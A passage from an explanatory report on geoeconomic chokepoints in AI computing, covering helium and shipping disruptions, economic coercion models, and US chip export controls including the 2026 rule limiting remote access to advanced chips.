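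ERCOT also postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of how much power each large project could have. Most applicants had just had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to take part, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus, so developers had a strong reason to cooperate. Within a week, a growing group of operators, including Skybox and Mara, had committed to Abbott's standards, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026).

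On 21 September Abbott asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners found in October that the agency was still clearing some construction permits, and it then suspended them and shut down its electronic filing system. Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after his request. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a pause of her own. Grid connections were handled separately. By November 93% of the 465 projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, and ERCOT planned to report its findings on 10 December, more than four months after the original order.

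The order covered data centres of every kind and size, and a developer could comply by answering the questions and meeting the conditions. That makes it closer to enforcing a common rule than to denying a rival access. But officials who know who owns each project and can decide the order of approvals could use those approvals to favour or punish particular companies. The first permit after the restart, which every applicant would have wanted, appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site, though one approval doesn't show favouritism.

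Texas has strong control over computing locally but weak control nationally. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers that the order might not apply to about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generated their own power without a grid connection. A company can also build in another state, though it may face another permitting authority there. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* noted that in September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted to pause new applications.

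### How chipmakers got through the helium shortage

The war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 tested whether closing a strait could stop chip production. Ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by 96% between February and March, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026). Qatar, which produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, sends virtually all its helium through the strait.

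Iranian strikes also shut down Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar produces helium. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the first strikes to 28 February, while Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, says the plant stopped on 2 March. Qatar said the damage would reduce its annual helium exports by 14% and might take up to five years to repair. The closure of the strait stopped far more of the supply than the damage did, at least at first.

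Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Helium has no practical substitute in most of these uses. Taiwan was particularly dependent on Qatar, which supplied nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports (a category that includes helium) in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea bought nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar.

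Suppliers soon began rationing helium. Airgas, an American industrial gas company, told one customer in March that it would deliver at most half the usual amount and add a surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. By October, spot prices had tripled, a former industry executive told CBS News in *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

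Chip production seems to have continued almost normally. TSMC said in March that it didn't expect a significant short-term effect, and it later reported a record third-quarter profit. SK Hynix said there was almost no chance that the shortage would affect it. In November a chemistry professor who follows the shortage told Marketplace, in *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), that she hadn't heard of any company closing a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller chipmaker in Minnesota, did report that one of its three suppliers had restricted allocations. Companies have reasons to play down shortages, but a serious loss of advanced chips would have been hard to hide.

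Stockpiles gave the chipmakers time to find other suppliers. The American share of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. The cost-share rule helps explain how the chipmakers secured new supplies. Helium is presumably a very small part of the cost of an advanced chip, so a chipmaker can pay three times the old price and outbid users who are more sensitive to price. If a government refused to sell helium to one country's chipmakers, offering more money would not help them unless they could buy through someone else.

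The switch also created a new dependence on the United States, which produced about 43% of the world's helium in 2025. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. If Washington required licenses for helium exports, it could choose which customers to supply, which Iran could not do by attacking Ras Laffan.

### Who decides which ships get through?

Hormuz is hard to replace because it is the only sea exit from the Persian Gulf. Veetil and Vemmarath distinguish such straits from those that ships can avoid by taking a longer route. They model trade among 87 economies and follow the loss of an input from one producer to the next. In their model, a sustained closure of Hormuz reduces world output by about 2.8%, and counting the pipelines that bypass the strait shrinks this loss by at most half. The model holds prices fixed and leaves out strategic reserves, so it describes a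 severe case.

The strait was still far from normal nine months after the war began. It had handled about 138 vessels a day in 2025, but between 22 and 25 November 2026 the US Navy counted about 32 assisted crossings a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). Unassisted crossings were few, at least among ships broadcasting their positions. Attackers had struck 17 tankers there since the start of November.

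Iran and the United States both tried to control which ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran demanded transit permits, according to the tracking site hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026). An American blockade had turned back or diverted 147 vessels by November, according to Hilotin's *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*. Neither country had exclusive authority, so a ship acceptable to one might still be in danger from the other.

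The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, tried more explicitly to choose which ships could pass through the Bab al-Mandab strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. They announced a "selective embargo" on 20 July and have said that non-Saudi commercial ships may pass safely. Even so, Gulf News' *Bab al-Mandab ship traffic shows signs of recovery* (2026) reported that traffic had not returned to its earlier level by November. Shipowners who don't trust such promises may stay away even when nobody intends to attack them.

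Choosing which ships may pass is also a less precise way to control who ends up with the goods than an export licence, which can name the final user. Helium is much the same wherever it comes from, so a Korean company whose Qatari shipment is stuck can buy from America and leave some other buyer short.

### Taiwan, cables and data centres

Advanced chips are light and valuable enough to leave Taiwan by air, so stopping ships would not by itself stop their export. Veetil and Vemmarath also find that ships can go around the waters between Taiwan and the Philippines. Closing that passage together with the Malacca and Korea straits costs about 0.4% of world output in their model, far less than closing Hormuz.

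The model assumes that air freight continues, so it doesn't show what a full blockade of Taiwan would do. China has rehearsed a sea blockade of the island in large exercises since 2022. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, along with many of the materials its chip factories use. A blockade that cut off the factories' power would interrupt supply to customers everywhere, including Chinese ones. China could let selected ships through, but it would also need to control TSMC's production or exports to decide who received the company's chips.

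Submarine cables connect users to computers in other countries. In September 2025, damage to several cables in the Red Sea slowed some traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft rerouted the data. Cutting a cable generally affects everyone whose traffic uses it, but the company or government that operates the network has a better chance of blocking one user without disconnecting the others.

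Data centres became targets in the Iran war. Amazon said in March 2026 that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had caused damage. Its cloud services in the region had outages, and it advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work elsewhere. The attackers could choose which building to hit, but many unrelated customers shared the machines inside it. Amazon still controlled who could use the remaining capacity.

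## How does a large share of supply become power over buyers?

A large share of supply becomes power when whoever controls it can cut buyers off, and losing access would hurt buyers more than doing what the controller wants. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, follow the political scientist Robert Dahl in defining power as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A monopolist can make its customers pay more, but a government that controls a supply of chips might also make customers stop buying from a rival country, reveal who their own customers are, or follow a safety rule.

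Clayton and colleagues trace the modern study of such power to *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman had in mind Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He judged a country's dependence by the harm it would suffer if trade with a partner stopped. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, stress that for him this depended on substitution, meaning how well the country could find other suppliers and customers. A country that buys all its coal from one neighbour isn't very dependent if ten others would sell it the same coal at about the same price.

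Economists in the 1940s had no good way to calculate such substitutions. Hirschman thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one large trading country, and he devised the concentration index that became the HHI. Bhattathiripad and Veetil point out that nearly everyone since then has also used recorded trade as a stand-in for dependence. But trade records don't show where else a country could buy.

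### Why the United States cut Iran off from SWIFT but not from the internet

Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions able to use the hub. If it lacks either, even a buyer with no alternative has little to fear from it. They tested their argument by comparing the internet with SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions.

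SWIFT became a hub for commercial reasons. European and American banks founded it in the 1970s partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. Each bank that joined made membership more useful to the others, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions were exchanging more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

Governments first wanted to use SWIFT for surveillance. In 1992 it turned down a request for its records from an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy at a data centre in Virginia.

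Cutting banks off from SWIFT was harder for the United States, since SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it went on serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving the banks on an EU list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran later made reconnection a top priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU or the United States could easily have cut the banks off alone, because the EU had no equivalent of the Treasury's sanctions office and the United States would have had trouble overcoming united European opposition.

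Events in 2018 make European consent look less essential. The United States had left the Iran nuclear agreement and again threatened SWIFT with sanctions. SWIFT cut off major Iranian banks despite the EU's objections, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Evidently, a government without full jurisdiction over a company can still get its way if it can hurt the company badly enough.

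The United States had a stronger legal hold on the internet, because most of the dominant web companies and many of the main connections are on its territory. Its intelligence agencies used that position to obtain foreigners' data from technology companies under the PRISM programme and to tap traffic on AT&T's network. But the government rarely cut anyone off. No agency had powers over web companies like the Treasury's powers over banks, and the government had committed to leaving online commerce mostly alone. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet helped American companies and spread democracy, and they even exempted some communication technology from the sanctions on Iran.

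Those beliefs make the comparison less conclusive. If officials thought openness was in their interest, they might have left the internet alone even if they had had a suitable agency. In AI hardware, by contrast, the United States has shown that it wants to refuse some buyers and has an office that issues export licences. A government with authority over a cloud provider may be able to use the provider both to monitor customers and to deny them access.

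### What a buyer will put up with

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the buyer's choice into a model. A powerful country, which they call a hegemon, offers a foreign company continued access to its goods in return for costly concessions. The company can refuse, but then it loses access. It accepts only if

V − T ≥ V₀

Here V is the company's profit with access, after any changes the hegemon demands, and T is any payment to the hegemon. V₀ is the company's profit without access, once it has rearranged its purchases as well as it can. Economists call the left side the inside option and V₀ the outside option.

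Suppose a data-centre company would earn $100 million a year with American chips and $70 million without them, so access is worth $30 million a year. If Washington made access conditional on dropping a Chinese supplier, and this cost the company $20 million, it would agree. It would refuse if Washington also demanded a $15 million payment, because the total of $35 million is more than access is worth. Washington's power over the company is the $30 million difference in earnings before any demands.

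The gap grows if access becomes more valuable or the alternatives get worse. A hegemon can do both by selling its product cheaply, which keeps foreign competitors from reaching an efficient size. Something similar can happen without a government plan, as it did when developers adopted Nvidia's CUDA. Clayton and colleagues argue that the economies of scale that make one worldwide system efficient also make buyers dependent on it.

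The model fits a common rule better than it fits denial. An AI developer would follow a safety rule to keep its chips as long as following the rule hurt it less than losing them. A company that has been denied chips can't win access by making concessions, so the gap only measures how much the ban hurts it.

A hegemon can also ask for too much. In the simplest version of the model, it demands the full value of access, which leaves foreign countries no better off than if they had relied on their own suppliers. Each country therefore does best to avoid the hegemon's product from the start, and they all lose the benefits of a shared system. Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemon gains more power if it commits in advance to demanding less, for example through an international organisation. Real buyers can't be sure that a hegemon will demand so much, so they probably won't avoid its product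 as completely.

### Why 95% of supply gives much more power than 85%

To compare targets of different sizes, Clayton and colleagues measure power as the difference between the logarithms of profit with and without access, before the hegemon demands anything:

Power = ln V − ln V₀

For the data-centre company this is ln 100 − ln 70, or about 0.36.

Calculating V₀ requires the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily the company can replace one supplier's input with another's. If σ is 5 and one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the company reduces its purchases from the first relative to the second by about 5%. A low σ means the inputs are hard to swap.

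The model assumes that σ stays constant within each group of inputs. The cost of a bundle of inputs from several suppliers is then

P = (Σ aₖ pₖ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where pₖ is supplier k's price and aₖ reflects how useful its input is to the buyer. Each supplier's term, as a fraction of the sum, equals its share of the buyer's spending. Removing a supplier with share s leaves 1 − s of the sum, so the cost of the bundle is multiplied by

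(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

The bundle costs more even though no remaining supplier raises its price, because the buyer has to use more of the inputs that suit it less.

The effect on profit depends on how much the company spends on the bundle. If it buys the whole bundle abroad, the paper's formula reduces to

Power = β/(1 − β) × Ω × ln(cost multiplier)

Ω is the bundle's share of the company's costs, and β describes how output grows as the company uses more of everything. The paper sets β at 0.8, so a 1% rise in all input costs reduces profit by about 4%. The table applies these formulas to a bundle that makes up 10% of costs.

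| Share of supply lost | Cost multiplier (σ = 5) | Fall in profit (σ = 5) | Cost multiplier (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 7% | 2.00 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 17% | 6.67 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 26% | 20.00 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 37% | 100.00 |

With σ = 5, losing a supplier with 95% of the market raises the cost of the bundle by 111%, compared with 61% for a supplier with 85%. The gap is large because three times as much supply remains in the second case, 15% instead of 5%. Reducing a controller's share from 50% to 40% would make much less difference, since the cost increase would only fall from 19% to 14%. At a 100% share the formula gives an infinite cost, so it can't describe ASML's monopoly in EUV machines unless the bundle also includes older lithography machines.

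Strictly, s is a share of one buyer's spending, not of the world market. A chip designer may buy all or none of its advanced packaging from TSMC, whatever TSMC's share of the packaging market.

Allies are valuable because the multiplier rises steeply as the share of supply cut off nears 100%. If a government could stop only SK Hynix's sales of high-bandwidth memory, about 57% of the market, the multiplier at σ = 5 would be roughly 1.2. Stopping Samsung's sales as well would raise it to about 1.5, and if Micron also stopped selling, the target would have no supplier left. The real costs would probably be higher at each stage, because memory made for one accelerator may be harder to swap than an elasticity of 5 implies.

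Clayton and colleagues found the same pattern in finance. In their 2019 data, the United States and its allies often provided more than 80 or 90% of a country's imported financial services. They put the elasticity at 1.78 for finance and 6 for other goods and services, so a lost financial supplier is much harder to replace. They conclude that finance is an important source of American power even though most countries spend little on it. They also find that nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. Their categories are too broad to show China's control of particular minerals, or anyone's control of particular chips.

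### What market share leaves out

These calculations assume that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at unchanged prices. Clayton and colleagues describe their estimates as medium-run and leave the time needed to build new capacity to future research. Makers of advanced chips can rarely increase output that much within a few months.

Suppose the controller makes 85 of every 100 units of the world's supply and its competitors make 15. A buyer that needs one unit can probably get it from the competitors. A country that used to buy 20 units, 17 of them from the controller, would need the competitors to more than double their output. The formula gives a multiplier of 1.61 in both cases, so it understates the short-run harm to the large buyer. The shortage would ease if other customers switched to the controller's unsold units and left more of the competitors' output for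 the country. Switching is easy with an interchangeable product such as helium, but hard with a chip designed for one factory's process.

Inventories and qualification times can matter as much as market share. A buyer has to stop production only if its stocks run out before a replacement is ready. With six months of stock and a substitute that takes 18 months to qualify, the buyer would lose a year's output. If qualification took three months, the buyer would lose nothing, even if the old supplier had the whole market. Stocks helped chipmakers get through the loss of Qatari helium in 2026, but few companies could store enough advanced chips to last until a rival developed a process that matched TSMC's.

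Switching costs, such as the cost of rewriting programs that use CUDA, at first add to the controller's power because they make leaving more expensive. But the buyer pays most of them only once, and after it switches, the same controller has much less power over it.

### How much a cutoff hurts the country that imposes it

A country's threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt that country. The model of the hegemon avoids this problem by assuming that the hegemon threatens individual companies so small that it loses nothing by excluding one. Bhattathiripad and Veetil instead define a country as powerful if ending trade would hurt its partner more than itself.

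In one study, researchers used 2022 trade data for 80 economies and 50 industries to simulate a break in trade between every pair of countries, 3,160 pairs in all. Each break stops trade in both directions, except for some that evades the sanctions. Companies then shift part of the lost trade to their existing suppliers and customers, in proportion to how much they already trade with each, and the rest is not replaced. Prices stay fixed. A factory that runs short of one input can't easily substitute another, so the losses spread to its customers. The researchers then compare the two countries' losses, each measured as a share of that country's total economic activity.

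In the median pair of countries, a break between the two would make one lose more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. Only about one pair in seven is close to balanced, and in nearly three in ten the larger loss is at least ten times the smaller. Canada or Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 of its partners, and China is the stronger side against all but one.

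A larger economy has an advantage mostly because the same loss is a smaller share of its output. A loss of $100 billion is 10% of a $1 trillion economy but only 1% of a $10 trillion one. The trade balance explains almost nothing about which country has more power. The United States comes out stronger than China even though it buys far more from China than it sells there.

These results come from a model, not actual sanctions, and they cover all trade between two countries, whereas a chip ban stops one product. A country that would lose less than its partner if all trade stopped could still lose more from a narrower cutoff if the partner controls something it can't replace, such as gallium. National percentages also don't show who bears the loss. A ban on exporting accelerators might barely affect the American economy but shut Nvidia out of a large market, and Nvidia can lobby against it.

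### When to press a company and when to press its government

A state that wants to change what a foreign company does can threaten the company or its government. To keep lithography machines out of China, for example, Washington could pressure ASML or the Dutch government. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask which target gives the state more influence.

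The main example is a small European country where companies use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. The equipment becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Washington wants the companies to stop using it and threatens to withhold American goods if they refuse. If Washington presses them separately, each considers only its own costs and ignores the loss to the others when its departure makes the equipment less useful. The country's government would consider that loss too, so it would resist more strongly. But the government also cares about other industries, so Washington can threaten one that relies heavily on American goods unless the government limits Huawei.

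Suppose Huawei's equipment is worth $60 million a year to an industry if every company uses it, but only $30 million once each company expects the others to drop it. American goods are worth $35 million a year to that industry and $10 million to the rest of the economy. Threatening to cut off American goods would persuade the companies to drop Huawei, because they would give up $30 million to keep $35 million. The same threat would not persuade the government, which would have to give up $60 million to keep $45 million.

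Now suppose that American goods are worth only $20 million to the industry but $50 million to the rest of the economy. The companies won't give up Huawei completely, since they would lose $30 million to keep $20 million. But the government will make them give it up, because it would otherwise lose $70 million.

A state therefore gains more by pressing companies when it has strong leverage over those whose behaviour it wants to change, and when the technology depends heavily on other users. Pressing the government works better when most of the state's leverage is over other industries. This option also becomes more attractive as the state cares more about stopping the activity, because the state can then give up other demands to get its way.

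The advantage of putting pressure on companies depends on what they expect one another to do. In the first case, if the companies expected one another to keep Huawei, the equipment would still be worth $60 million to them and they would refuse. The model also assumes that a government can make its companies do anything it likes and does nothing to protect them when Washington threatens them directly.

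The case for pressing companies fits ASML poorly. ASML has no competitors in EUV machines, so Washington can't weaken its position by getting a rival to comply. The model implies that Washington should press the Dutch government, which has other industries to protect, unless Washington already has enough leverage over ASML or US export rules already cover the machines.

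## How does a government close a chokepoint?

The United States closes chokepoints in computing mainly by requiring licences. Its Export Administration Regulations set out which goods need one, and for which countries, customers and uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these regulations. BIS can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so the government can use the same requirement to deny chips to a rival, to get something in return for them, or to find out who is buying.

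### From the item to the penalty

An exporter first checks whether the regulations list the product. Each type of controlled product has a classification number, such as 3A090 for accelerators above certain performance levels and 4A090 for computers that contain them. These entries specify performance rather than brand names, so they usually cover a new, faster chip as soon as it goes on sale.

The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and its strictest chip controls apply to Macau and Group D:5, 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. In October 2023, BIS extended many of the controls to groups D:1 and D:4 because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) put the new total at 43 countries.

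A sale to an unrestricted country may still need a licence because of the customer. The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy, and BIS imposes extra licence requirements on any transaction that involves one of them. Since 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Listed companies could still buy through unlisted subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Weeks later, after a trade truce with China, BIS (2025) suspended this change until 9 November 2026, and it may prolong the suspension.

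A product's intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. A supplier of otherwise unrestricted equipment may need a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the equipment in a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The October 2022 rule also restricted what Americans could do for certain Chinese chip factories, even when no controlled American product was involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

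Officials review each licence application under a published policy. For advanced chips, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that officials now presume approval for D:1 and D:4 countries and the United Arab Emirates, and denial for most sales to D:5 countries. They review applications to sell some less powerful chips to China case by case. BIS can also block a sale by never answering the application, since the exporter can't ship without a licence.

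Companies that ship without an export license risk heavy fines. In February 2026, BIS announced that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, had agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports. A foreign company may fear being added to the Entity List more than a fine, because it could lose the American tools, parts and software it needs to operate.

### How the rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

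The foreign direct product rule can extend American export rules to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if the chip has no American parts and never enters the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of equipment based on American designs. Almost every advanced chip qualifies, because engineers lay out its circuits with software from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, and factories use American machines to etch and inspect the wafers.

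Suppose a Shanghai company designs an accelerator and orders it from TSMC. The chip is subject to American rules because American software or machines were used to produce it. Its performance places it under 3A090, and the customer is headquartered in China. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to deliver the chip, much as it would if it had made the chip in Arizona. The controls still apply to the chip if a Malaysian company later builds it into a server.

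TSMC has good reason to comply because it depends on American equipment, software and customers. But a Chinese buyer can try to hide its identity by ordering through another company. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, that China had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC.

BIS also claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain enough American content. The usual minimum is 25% of the product, or 10% for sanctioned countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. In December 2024, BIS dropped the minimum for some chipmaking machines and claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign machines that contain even one American chip. It also told exporters to presume that all such machines do. Mondaq concluded that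 the new rules affected virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world.

### Why lithography controls needed the Netherlands and Japan

In practice, Washington sought the agreement of the countries that made the machines, even though its rules might appear to let it control ASML's machines alone. When BIS restricted American chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy many Japanese machines and most of ASML's older lithography machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light. The restrictions therefore risked sending American toolmakers' business to foreign competitors without depriving China of very much.

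The Dutch government had already kept EUV machines out of China by withholding an export licence. In 2023 it extended its controls to the more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, and Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq, the American rules that followed in October seemed meant to match the Dutch and Japanese ones.

A Dutch or Japanese licence requirement applies no matter how many American parts a machine contains, so a toolmaker can't escape it by replacing them. It also gives that country's customs officers the authority to stop a shipment. The US rules of December 2024 had exemptions for companies in some allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemptions gave allies a reason to run their own controls, but also left them in charge of part of the chokepoint.

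### Measuring a chip against the threshold

BIS measures accelerators by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for either. "Dense" means the chip performs every operation. In its data sheets, Nvidia often lists a figure twice as high, based on the assumption that the chip can skip half the calculations because some numbers are zero.

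The main version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 4.0 terabytes per second |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of 3A090. The H100 and H200 score more than three times that. BIS also looks at performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres), because otherwise a company could make several small chips, each below 4,800, and use them together.

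Nvidia made the H20 for China, and it falls just under the limits. The lower tier of control starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips whose performance density isn't very low, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. But it reads its memory faster than an H100 does, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished language model. The H20 is weak for training but quite good at serving users, a difference that TPP doesn't capture.

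### How the controls grew from 2022 to early 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had both high processing performance and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections but left processing performance largely intact, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 to Chinese customers.

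On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with a test of performance density, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. It also expanded the controls to more countries and machines. Nvidia then designed the H20. Further rules in spring 2024 ran to 166 pages but made mostly minor changes to the controls, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, expanded its jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking machines and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. Restricting the memory made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators, even if they could manufacture the logic chips. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to investigate their customers more thoroughly. It also published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, but in May the Trump administration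 said it would not enforce the rule.

### How the H20 and H200 became bargaining chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published threshold. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to one company, without changing the rule for everyone. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

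The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal in which the United States sought rare-earth magnets from China. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control law forbids charging for licence applications.

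In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously denied licences for the H200 and its equivalents by default, but could now decide case by case. Exporters had to show that American customers had enough supply, vet their Chinese customers and submit the chips for independent testing. The government could collect its 25% through a tariff as the chips passed through the United States, which was legally safer than taxing the export.

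In nine months, the government went from blocking the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to considering licences for the H200, with a TPP of 15,832. This is hard to explain by military danger alone, because the H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance and faster memory. It makes more sense if officials were using the controls to bargain. By blocking the H20, they created something they could offer back to China, and the magnets gave them a reason to do so.

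Supporters also defended the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia chips would keep writing programs for CUDA and that Chinese chip designers would have fewer customers. Similarly, a hegemon in the model by Clayton and colleagues sells cheaply to keep buyers dependent. But buyers are less likely to become dependent if they expect Washington to reverse its policy again, and Beijing could tell them not to buy. The sales remained small in any case. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes them as limited shipments under licence.

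The revenue share was an odd concession because Nvidia, not China, owed the money. Nvidia might pass some of the cost on in higher prices, but the payment would not require any Chinese company to change how it used the chips. The rare-earth deal comes closer to coercion in Dahl's sense because the Chinese government controlled the rare earths and might otherwise have withheld them.

### The limit on renting chips

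Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could apparently rent them in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that these rentals supplied about two-fifths of China's AI computing power. BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), which it released on 16 November and put into effect on 19 November.

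The rule came at an awkward time for Commerce, just after Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. According to Commerce's own announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The company's headquarters, or that of its ultimate parent, determines where it is from. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out what the limit means in hardware:

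12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide access to at most 757 H100s or H200s, or 222 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. McGuire rounds these limits to about 800 H100s or 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips. The 757-chip limit is less than 4% of the 20,000-chip cluster whose power use Sastry and colleagues calculated, so it should seriously restrict the training of frontier models.

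The limit seems to apply to all the covered customers at a data centre together, so two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would exceed it. Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the buildings share work as "linked data centres", even over an ordinary digital connection. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unrelated operators. If it combined the chips for one training run, BIS could probably treat the data centres as linked. But separate copies of a finished model can answer users without exchanging much data, so the limit may be easier to avoid for serving a model than for training one.

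BIS expects chip sellers to obtain evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows about the prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Indirect access also counts towards the limit, for instance when a German company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese customer.

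The obligation continues after the sale, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs authorisation before it starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS does not define "significant" here or say which prohibition the licence would lift.

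BIS exempted systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. Officials will review applications for everything else above the limit case by case. The rule therefore doesn't commit the government to refusing them, and a future administration could trade permission to rent chips as the government traded permission to buy them.

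### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Officials reviewing an application will consider American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

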